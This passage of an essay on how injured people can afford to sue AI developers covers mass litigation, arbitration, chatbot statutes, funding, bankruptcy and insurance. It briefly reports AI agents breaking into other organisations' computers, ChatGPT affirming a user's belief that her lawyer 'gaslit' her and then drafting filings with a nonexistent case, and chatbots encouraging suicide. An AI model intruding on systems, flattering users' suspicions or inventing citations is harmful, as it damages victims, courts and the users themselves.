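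Plaintiffs also give up some control. The leadership team chooses which experts to hire and which documents to pursue, and a family that wants an early trial may have to wait. Each family can refuse a settlement, but defendants often make a group settlement conditional on nearly everyone accepting. A lawyer with 50 clients then has a strong reason to press the last few to agree.

### What bellwether trials cost and yield

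No ChatGPT case has yet gone to trial and reached a verdict, so the California litigation over social media is the best guide to what might come next. It includes thousands of suits, from which the judge chose three for the first bellwether trials. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 she again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and set the first trial for January 27.

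That trial ended in March with the $6 million verdict for K.G.M. against Meta and Google. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before trial. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta that month, in a suit by the state's attorney general.

The firms have not published what the K.G.M. trial cost. If they spent $4 million and take 40 percent of the $6 million verdict, they will lose $1.6 million on the case. They can still profit if the verdict raises settlements for their other clients. An average increase of $10,000 for 2,000 clients would add $20 million to the settlements and $8 million to the firms' fees. A firm with only one client could not have justified the same trial.

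A bellwether verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs or the companies in later cases, and a few verdicts are weak evidence of what thousands of cases are worth. If plaintiffs won half of all trials, the first three would all go the same way a quarter of the time. How the first cases are selected also matters, because each side wants its best cases heard first.

The next trials have also led to expensive disputes. The plaintiffs' lawyer asked to combine the second and third, which would save on witnesses, but Meta's lawyer called them "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides have also argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. Like the evidence of abuse in K.G.M.'s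 trial, this evidence bears on causation, the issue on which pooling cases saves the least money.

In the separate federal litigation, which also includes thousands of claims, the court scheduled the first bellwether trial for June 15, according to Bloomberg. Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

A company can prevent much of this pooling through its terms of service. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's terms required most American consumers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. They also barred class actions. Users could opt out only within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Such clauses are common but not universal. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025, for example, sent disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

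The Supreme Court has enforced class waivers even when they make a claim unaffordable. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants accused the card company of breaking antitrust law. Proving this would have taken an expert analysis costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no single merchant could recover more than $38,549. The Court held that the merchants still had to arbitrate individually. It reasoned that their federal right to pursue the claim did not guarantee that doing so would be worth the expense. A user who needed an engineer to prove a small loss from a chatbot would have the same problem.

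Many of the people whom AI injures never agreed to these terms, or can escape them.

| Who is suing | Does the user's arbitration clause apply? |
|---|---|
| An adult user | Usually, unless the user opted out in time |
| A user under 18 | Often not, because minors can cancel most contracts |
| A dead user's estate, for what the user suffered | Usually, if the clause bound the user |
| A dead user's family, for its own loss | It depends on the state: generally not in California, but generally yes in Texas |
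| Someone who never used the product | Generally not |

This helps explain why so many early chatbot suits concern teenagers and deaths. Parents like the Shamblins might have to pursue their wrongful death claim in court and their son's survival claim in arbitration, which would raise their costs. An adult who survived is in a weaker position, and three of the first eight plaintiffs in the California proceeding may be in that position.

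Companies that are not parties to the terms may be unable to rely on their arbitration clause. ChatGPT users brought a proposed class action against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

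Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once. Companies usually pay most of the fees in consumer and employment arbitration, so a class-action waiver can leave them paying fees on thousands of separate claims. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, with filing fees of roughly $9.5 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed more than 75,000 claims, mostly over recordings by its Alexa voice assistant.

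Mass arbitration gives companies a reason to settle that has little to do with the strength of the claims. At $2,000 in fees per case, 2,000 claims worth $100 each would cost a company $4 million to arbitrate and only $200,000 to pay in full. Companies have rewritten their terms to limit these fees. OpenAI's terms at the start of 2026 grouped similar claims into batches of up to 50 when 25 or more were filed together. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected Ticketmaster's rules for mass claims because they were unfair to customers.

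The method suits small claims that need little proof. It would not help much with an injury that takes five experts to explain, because an arbitrator's decision in one case normally does not bind arbitrators in later cases. Arbitration also tends to allow less discovery, and its results are mostly private, so later plaintiffs learn little from it.

### Representative actions in Europe

Contracts are less effective at keeping European consumers out of court, because EU law generally treats clauses that force them into arbitration as unfair, but these consumers have difficulty finding someone to lead a case. *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations, usually consumer associations, sue on behalf of a group to stop a practice or obtain compensation. The directive covers claims under the EU's product liability rules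 and, through an amendment made by the AI Act, claims under that Act.

Countries can choose whether consumers have to sign up to a class action or are included unless they opt out, though people who live in another country always have to sign up. The Netherlands includes its own residents unless they opt out. People seldom fill in a form to recover a small loss, so requiring them to sign up tends to leave a smaller group to share the cost. The loser-pays rule also puts the financial risk on the organisation that brings the case, which may have little money.

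In 2025, one of these organisations, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. A request like that is fairly cheap to bring because it concerns a single company policy. Claims for compensation would still require evidence about each injured person. Job applicants would generally need some other procedure, since the directive protects people only as consumers.

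## Other ways to make a claim affordable

Pooling does little for someone whose injury nobody else shares. A law firm will take her case only if its share of the damages (*a*), times the chance of recovery (*p*), times the damages (*D*), exceeds its cost (*C*). Legislatures, investors, charities, state officials, cheaper tribunals and chatbots that draft legal papers can each change part of that condition.

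| Device | What it changes | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | Raises *D* when the loss is small, and saves the cost of proving its size | Privacy violations, missing safety notices |
| Fee shifting | Adds a fee that does not depend on *D* | Strong claims for small sums |
| Litigation funding | Moves *C*, and the risk of losing it, to an investor | Large claims and groups of claims |
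| Nonprofit lawyers | Donors pay part of *C* | Cases that could change the law |
| Suits by state officials | The state sues, so no victim has to meet the condition | Practices that affect many people |
| Small-claims tribunals | Cuts *C* to a small fee | Small losses that are easy to prove |
| AI legal help | Cuts *C* and makes *a* equal to 1, but may leave *p* very low | Simple claims |

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

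Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting people's fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. JD Supra's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Actual Harm Unnecessary for Standing* explains that a person can recover $1,000 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus her lawyers' fees. The $1,000 rises to $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Lawyers call these fixed sums statutory damages, and a plaintiff can collect them without proving how much she lost.

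The theme park company Six Flags took a teenager's thumbprint for his season pass, and his mother sued without claiming that anyone had misused it. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A plaintiff in her position does not need to hire an economist or psychiatrist to prove harm. She has to show that the company took the print without proper consent, and she may be able to prove that from the company's own forms. Everyone the company scanned has nearly the same claim, which also makes a class action easier.

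In 2023 the court went further, holding in a case against the White Castle restaurant chain that every scan of an employee's finger was a new violation. An employee who scanned twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years could claim 2,500 violations, worth $2.5 million at $1,000 each. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* quotes White Castle's warning of "annihilative liability". The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 workers, though the court said that judges could award less.

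Illinois changed the law in August 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already pending, limiting recovery to $1,000 per person for negligence and $5,000 for intentional violations, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*. Illinois courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

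Suppose a case costs a firm $400,000, the firm would earn 25 percent of any recovery, and the chance of success is 80 percent because so little is in dispute. The firm breaks even if the recovery is $2 million. Under the White Castle rule, the claim of one employee with 2,500 scans could have exceeded that sum, but the firm now needs 2,000 employees with $1,000 claims. The law still seems strong enough to lead to suits against large companies. Jones Day (2019) reported that it had already led to far more litigation than any other American biometrics law, four years before the White Castle decision made damages per scan available. Employees of a small company depend more on the law's provision for lawyers' fees.

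### Making the defendant pay the fees

Fee shifting makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. American laws that use it to encourage suits usually apply it mainly for the plaintiff's benefit, so she does not face the full risk, as she would under a European loser-pays rule, of having to pay the defendant's lawyers if she loses. Judges normally calculate the fee award by multiplying the hours the lawyers reasonably spent by a market rate, and it can be many times the damages.

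Suppose a fee-shifting law applied to the standard case, which costs $400,000 to litigate and has a 40 percent chance of recovery. If a win also brought the firm a $400,000 fee award that it could keep, the damages needed to break even would fall from $2.5 million to $1.5 million.

Fee shifting alone does not make risky small claims worthwhile. If the damages are negligible, the firm spends $400,000 for a 40 percent chance of getting it back. Federal judges generally cannot increase a fee award to compensate lawyers for that risk, but California judges often can. If a judge doubled the fee, the firm would break even at a 50 percent chance of winning.

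### Who can enforce a chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) combines both devices. Someone who suffers "injury in fact" because a companion chatbot's operator broke this law can recover her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees and costs. She can also ask a court to order the operator to comply.

The injury requirement makes this law harder to use than Illinois's. A parent who discovers that a chatbot never gave her child the break reminders due every three hours has proof of a violation, but she also has to show that the missing reminders injured the child. California's courts will have to decide whether lost sleep or distress counts as an injury. They will also have to decide whether 100 missed reminders count as one violation or 100, the same kind of question that caused the White Castle dispute.

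In a death case, $1,000 is trivial, and SB 243's fee provision matters more. But the law requires the operator to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and a developer could argue that it complied by having one, even though the protocol failed in this conversation. California normally counts an expert's fees as recoverable costs only if the court appointed the expert, whereas Illinois's biometric law expressly covers expert fees. A family suing under SB 243 might therefore recover its lawyers' fees but still have to pay the psychiatrist out of its damages.

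Broad AI laws in the United States have mostly left enforcement to state attorneys general, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), but several newer chatbot laws let individuals sue. Oregon's law relies most on these private lawsuits because it doesn't provide for enforcement by the attorney general, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Main financial remedy |
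|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |
| Oregon SB 1546, companion chatbots, from January 2027 | Individuals only | $1,000 per violation |
| New York's AI companion law | Attorney general only | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 53, safety rules for frontier developers | Attorney general only | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

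California extended its protections for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), operators must either work out every user's age or treat everyone as a minor.

The lawsuits over Facebook's face-tagging software show how much the choice of enforcer matters. Illinois users sued under their state's biometric law in 2015 and obtained a $650 million settlement, from which about 1.6 million people received several hundred dollars each. Texas has a similar law from 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state did not file its first suit under that law until 2022, when it sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle. Texas obtained more money, but it took 13 years to bring a case, and the people in the photographs had no right to a share.

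### Investors and nonprofit law firms

Litigation funders pay a plaintiff's or law firm's costs in return for part of any recovery, and usually get nothing if the case fails. They look for strong evidence, a defendant that can pay, a result within a few years and damages far larger than the budget. Many want damages of about ten times their investment. By that standard, a $400,000 case would need damages of $4 million, well above the $2.5 million a contingency firm needs to break even in the standard example. Funders therefore help most when a claim is large but the firm lacks cash, and much less when the claim is small. They also lend to firms against a whole group of cases, which works better for litigation like the ChatGPT lawsuits than for one family's case.

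Funders often charge two to four times the money they advance, or 20 to 40 percent of the recovery. In an earlier example, a client kept $450,000 of a $900,000 settlement after a one-third fee and $150,000 in expenses. If a funder had advanced that $150,000 and charged her three times as much, she would have kept only $150,000 of the settlement.

Senator Thom Tillis has proposed taxing litigation funders' profits at 40.8 percent under current rates, according to Proskauer's *Senator Tillis Introduced a Bill Taxing Proceeds of Litigation Financing Agreements*. Suppose a funder invests $400,000 in a case for a 40 percent chance of receiving $1.2 million. It expects $480,000 back, but the tax would cut that to about $349,000 if it could not deduct its losses on other cases, so it would have to charge more or refuse the case. One funder said the tax would "knock out our industry", according to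 Bloomberg Government's *Litigation Funders Fight 41% Tax in Senate Bill, Warn of Harm* (2025). The proposal failed in summer 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Litigation Finance Tax Fight Heads for Second Round, Tillis Says* (2025) reported that Tillis would try again.

Another bill would require plaintiffs in federal class actions and multidistrict litigation to disclose outside funding and the agreements behind it, according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *Sens. Grassley, Tillis, Kennedy, Cornyn Introduce Litigation Funding Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The institute is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and supports the bill. Disclosure can reveal an investor's conflict of interest, but it can also show a developer how long its opponent can afford to fight. In *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Tax 'Em* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer Adam Levitt argues that funders help plaintiffs survive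 long enough to win against richer companies. The bill would not apply to the grouped ChatGPT cases, because they are in a state court.

Nonprofit law firms can take cases that no investor would fund, because their donors do not expect a profit. If the client agrees, they can also pursue a ruling when a contingency firm would prefer to settle. But few nonprofits could repeatedly pay for five experts and a long trial. Tech Justice Law shares its cases with private firms. In such partnerships, the nonprofit can contribute its knowledge of the technology while the firm supplies money and trial lawyers. The cases usually have to be large enough to interest the firm, however, so someone with a $60,000 employment claim may still not find a lawyer.

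### State attorneys general

A state can sue a company over its conduct towards all the state's residents without waiting for any of them to find a lawyer. Kentucky brought the first state case over chatbot harm in January 2026, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits that share the same lawyers and many identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix describe.

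The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A state suing over deceptive marketing can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its staff knew, and usually does not need a psychiatrist to explain one person's death. The arbitration clauses in users' contracts generally do not bind the state. OpenAI will have to answer similar claims in nine state courts, so the states are giving up some of the savings of a single case.

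Victims may receive little of the money a state recovers. Consumer protection laws typically provide for civil penalties, which go to the state, and restitution, which goes to consumers. Restitution usually returns what people paid for a product, so a family whose son used the free version of ChatGPT may receive none. A state can insist on a more generous settlement. The national opioid settlements, for example, require states to spend most of the money on treating and preventing addiction, though most of it goes to programmes rather than directly to the people harmed.

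Bernard and Hendrix think the August 2026 settlement between Meta and state attorneys general is likely to encourage the OpenAI suits, which repeat many of the same claims. A state settlement can change a company's product for every child in the state, but a family normally receives compensation only if the terms set money aside for individuals. Such settlements do not normally cancel private injury claims, so families can still sue, and they may be able to use documents that the states' lawyers have already paid to obtain.

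### A suit that asks for no damages

In November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that the defendants "must be stopped" and argues that they are building systems they cannot control. It cites executives' own warnings of catastrophe and incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

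The nonprofits are seeking a court order, and a private plaintiff cannot recover damages under California's unfair competition law. With no damages, *D* is zero and a contingency fee is worth nothing. The plaintiffs' lawyers come from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and two private firms. They may be able to recover fees if they win, because California lets judges award fees in cases that benefit the public.

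The suit avoids the cost of proving what caused an individual injury, but the plaintiffs must still show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. Persuading a judge to halt the development of frontier models will be far harder, and could require experts on several companies' systems. Two months before the nonprofits filed, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could win such a case before a disaster happened.

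### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears claims of up to C$5,000 and expects most people to represent themselves. In February 2024, it awarded him C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for tribunal fees. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

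Moffatt needed no expert because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and another page of the airline's website contradicted it. The tribunal could see that the airline had given him wrong information without knowing how the chatbot worked. His loss was easy to calculate from the fares. Even if he had expected a 50 percent chance of winning C$650, the claim would have been worth C$325 to him, against C$125 in fees and some of his time.

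Small-claims courts in the United States could handle similar disputes. California's accept claims of up to $12,500 from individuals. OpenAI's arbitration terms at the start of 2026 made an exception for small claims. These courts suit a customer whom a chatbot misled about a price. They are much less useful to a rejected job applicant, who would need a statistical analysis of the software. Parents suing over a teenager's suicide have lost far more than any small-claims court can award. Moffatt sued the company that deployed the chatbot. If he had sued the company that built it, he would have had to show why that company owed him anything.

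### Chatbots as legal help

A person who represents herself keeps all the damages and pays no lawyer, so even a weak claim can look worth filing. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96 percent of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. With a federal filing fee of $405, a plaintiff who has a 4 percent chance of winning breaks even at damages of about $10,000, leaving aside her time and the chance of a settlement. Drafting a complaint used to take skill or many hours, but a chatbot can now do it in minutes.

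Federal filings by people without lawyers have risen sharply since ChatGPT appeared. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone appeared without a lawyer had long been about 11 percent but reached 16.8 percent in 2025. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, an AI detector flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people without lawyers filed 41,490 federal suits in 2025, up from an average of about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022.

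Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights laws also led people to sue. It adds that AI detectors can be unreliable, especially on writing by non-native English speakers. These objections are reasonable, and some people who used a chatbot would have sued anyway. But the filing rate had been almost flat for years before ChatGPT and then rose by about three percentage points a year, so AI probably explains a good part of the increase.

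Easier filing has not yet made each case more likely to succeed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints written by people without lawyers since ChatGPT's release, and compared those that showed signs of AI drafting with the rest. The AI-flagged complaints cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged cases and 8.4 percent of the others. Only 47 flagged cases had reached such a judgment, so that difference could easily be chance. The complaints also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

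Injury cases need expert evidence however good the complaint is, so AI could help them more by reducing a law firm's hours. If sorting documents with AI cut the firm's cost from $400,000 to $320,000, the damages needed to break even would fall from $2.5 million to $2 million, though the developer's lawyers would save money too.

Poor filings burden other people. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers were producing 158 percent more court record entries in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Poor filings can also hurt the users. In 2024, a Missouri appeals court ordered a man representing himself to pay his opponent $10,000 after he filed a brief full of invented cases. Amir and colleagues warn that someone who does not know about such penalties may bring a claim that loses money on average. A 2 percent risk of owing $10,000 costs $200 on average,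 four times what their hypothetical passenger, Joe, paid for his cancelled flight.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is suing OpenAI to recover the cost of answering court filings produced with ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts the insurer's allegations about Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim in January 2024. Her lawyer later told her that she could not reopen it. She asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her, and it said he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case. If each filing took the insurer's lawyers four hours at $400 an hour, answering them all cost more than $96,000.

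The insurer, Nippon, accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre to abuse the courts. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that users are responsible for misusing ChatGPT and that software cannot intend anything. Nippon replies that it is suing the company that trained the model and is responsible for it. The case was still pending in October 2026. If Nippon wins, OpenAI would have good reason to stop ChatGPT from drafting court papers. Joe would then again have to choose between a $500 lawyer and working out for himself how to sue the airline.

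## Whether a winning plaintiff can collect: insolvency and insurance

The calculations so far have assumed that a developer that loses in court can pay what it owes. Some cannot, and a contingency-fee lawyer earns a share only of money that actually arrives. If *k* is the share of the damages that the firm expects to collect after winning, it takes a case when

*a* × *p* × *k* × *D* > *C*

The standard example assumes a cost of $400,000, a 40 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent fee. The firm then breaks even at damages of $2.5 million if the defendant can pay in full and $5 million if it can pay half. A fixed limit on what the defendant can pay is worse for the plaintiff, because losses above the limit do not increase the fee.

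| What the defendant can pay | Expected fee, $3 million loss | Expected fee, $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $480,000 | $1.6 million |
| $5 million of insurance and nothing else | $480,000 | $800,000 |
| Half of any judgment | $240,000 | $800,000 |
| $1 million in all | $160,000 | $160,000 |

The firm needs an expected fee of more than $400,000, so it would refuse to sue the defendant in the last row no matter how badly the plaintiff was injured.

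### Character.AI runs out of money

Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its filing listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

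Character.AI would have been in financial trouble even without lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration, says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company told the court that possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to its failure.

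The lawsuits also made the company harder to sell. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's investment banker told the court another bank had approached about 28 potential buyers and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The feedback was that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The banker was arguing for a quick auction, so he had a reason to stress the earlier search, but his explanation is plausible. A buyer might have supplied money to pay the plaintiffs' claims.

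Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's technology, and paid $7.5 million of it before the bankruptcy. It also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) describes a term sheet in which Disney expected to spend about $180 million over three years on pay and retention for roughly 65 employees. That money goes directly to them, so creditors cannot claim it. Most of it is pay for future work, but the $30 million set aside for retention bonuses looks more like part of the price of the business.

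Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the rest of the company, bidding over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, brand and models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund, Octave Fund I, formed the buyer in November and owns it. The judge still had to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

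The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. With Disney's $20 million, the sales would bring in $44.7 million, or $37.2 million without Disney's early payment. If Character.ai kept losing $8 million a month, it would use up another $21 million between the filing and the planned closing on December 31. Its losses have probably fallen since most of the staff left, but creditors still seem unlikely to receive everything they are owed.

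### How bankruptcy treats an injury claim

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the company. If Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a family suing it would have to stop and file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. The family could still ask for a jury in an ordinary court to decide what an injury or death claim is worth, but it might have to wait a long time. States could continue suits that enforce their consumer protection laws, but they could not collect money outside the bankruptcy.

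People whom the company injured have no special place in the queue for payment.

| Usual order of payment | Who is paid |
|---|---|
| 1 | Secured lenders, from the assets pledged to them |
| 2 | Bankruptcy lawyers, bankers and the cost of running the business during the case |
| 3 | Some unpaid wages and taxes |
| 4 | General unsecured creditors, including suppliers and injured people |
| 5 | Fines and punitive damages, if the company is liquidated |
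| 6 | Shareholders |

The company lists Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which have sued it, among its 20 largest unsecured creditors. Families will have to share whatever money remains with those states and with ordinary suppliers. Suppose $25 million remains for general unsecured creditors, who are owed $50 million before injury claims are counted. Each would receive 50 cents on the dollar. If juries valued the injury claims at another $50 million, everyone would receive 25 cents. A family with a $3 million judgment would get $750,000, and its lawyers' 40 percent fee would fall from $1.2 million to $300,000.

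A lender or supplier can charge a risky company more or refuse to deal with it, but the parents of a teenager harmed by its product had no chance to set terms beforehand. Partly for this reason, Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in 1996 that secured lenders should not have full priority over creditors who cannot adjust their terms. Lenders would then charge dangerous companies more, which could make those companies more careful. But if lenders could not tell safe startups from dangerous ones, safe startups would also find it harder to borrow.

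Character.AI's January 2026 settlements with Garcia and four other families are confidential. If the company paid promptly, the families can probably keep the money even if it later files for bankruptcy, because a bankruptcy court can generally recover payments to ordinary creditors only if they were made in the 90 days before the filing. If the company still owes the money, the families are probably general unsecured creditors. Any share that Google or an insurer agreed to pay should be safer. Families who sue later gain little from these settlements, which set no precedent and may have used up money that could have paid later claims.

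The sale will also separate the claims from the business. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when it was offering only $10 million, required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. Families would then have to collect from the sale proceeds while the new owner kept running the app. A buyer that inherited the lawsuits would have paid much less, or nothing, so this is less unfair than it sounds.

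Some injured users may never learn that they had to file a claim. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to inform users through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail. Mailing 163 million people would cost more than the company is worth, but poor notice can weaken the buyer's protection against users' claims. General Motors sold its business out of bankruptcy in 2009 without notifying drivers of a dangerous ignition switch its staff knew about. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the sale order could not block those drivers' claims against the new company.

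### Suing Google and the founders instead

The automatic stay in bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants. Character.AI still faces private lawsuits, according to The News International, and a family that has not settled can also sue Google and the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. If Character.AI went bankrupt, the judge could temporarily extend the stay to Google and the founders. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel a family's claims against parties that are not bankrupt unless the family agrees.

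Google can pay. In 2024 it reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both founders. Much of that money went to shareholders more than two years before the bankruptcy, so creditors may find it hard to recover it. A plaintiff who sues Google or the founders has to prove what each of them did wrong. The judge in Garcia's case let two such theories against Google proceed, but the case settled before trial.

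### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company that cannot pay a judgment is "judgment-proof". Shavell explained in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that this weakens the incentive to take care, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose an app maker with $10 million in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm, and a $500,000 safety measure would halve that chance. The measure is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average of $1 million in harm (1 percent of $100 million). But under strict liability it saves the company an average of only $100,000 (1 percent of the $10 million it can lose), so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. The measure would pay for itself only if the company had at least $50 million in assets.

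A negligence rule reduces the problem in this example. If a reasonable company would take the measure, a company that takes it is not liable. It then avoids a 2 percent chance of losing its assets, so the measure is worth its cost once those assets reach $25 million. This assumes that plaintiffs can prove whether the company took the measure, which is often the expensive part of a case.

The prospect of losing the business can make a company's owners careful even when an injured person could collect little. If investors value a startup at $1 billion but a court could sell its assets for only $10 million, its failure would cost them far more than injured people could recover. The prospect of failure has less effect on a startup that is about to run out of money anyway, or on owners who have already taken money out, as Character.AI's shareholders did through the Google deal.

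### Which developers can pay

Small app makers are the most likely to be judgment-proof. They can rent or download a powerful model and reach millions of users while owning almost nothing that a court could sell. A plaintiff's lawyer will therefore look for a way to also sue the model's supplier, which may have had little control over the app.

Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are rich companies such as Meta, while others are universities or small teams. An American judgment against a foreign developer, such as China's DeepSeek, could be hard to collect. The person who modifies or misuses a model may also have no money. Character.AI had begun adapting open-weight models to save money, according to Bot Mutiny. A family could try to sue the original developer of such a model, but would have to show that the original model, and not only the company's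 changes to it, contributed to the harm.

Frontier labs can pay for almost any individual death or injury. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the $3 million claim in the table. The labs become judgment-proof only when the harm is enormous, such as a pandemic that a model helped someone start. Their valuations overstate what victims could collect, because much of that value depends on staff who can leave and on investors' confidence, which a catastrophe would destroy.

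### Why lawyers look for insurance

When a defendant is not rich, injured people usually collect from its liability insurance. The insurer pays damages up to a limit and normally pays the defence lawyers too. The insurance generally remains available if the company goes bankrupt, and bankruptcy judges often let plaintiffs continue a lawsuit if they will collect only from the insurance.

For *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law in Action* (2001), the law professor Tom Baker interviewed injury lawyers in Connecticut. The lawyers seldom tried to collect an individual defendant's own money, and usually treated the defendant's insurance limit as the most they could get. Companies generally have more assets than individuals do, but a startup with few assets also has little to collect beyond its insurance.

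*Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) notes that plaintiffs tend to sue insured defendants and often word their claims to fit the policy. But evidence that increases an award can also make it harder to collect from the insurer. For example, evidence that a company knew its chatbot was encouraging suicide may anger a jury and justify punitive damages, but policies usually exclude intentional harm, and California does not let insurers pay punitive damages.

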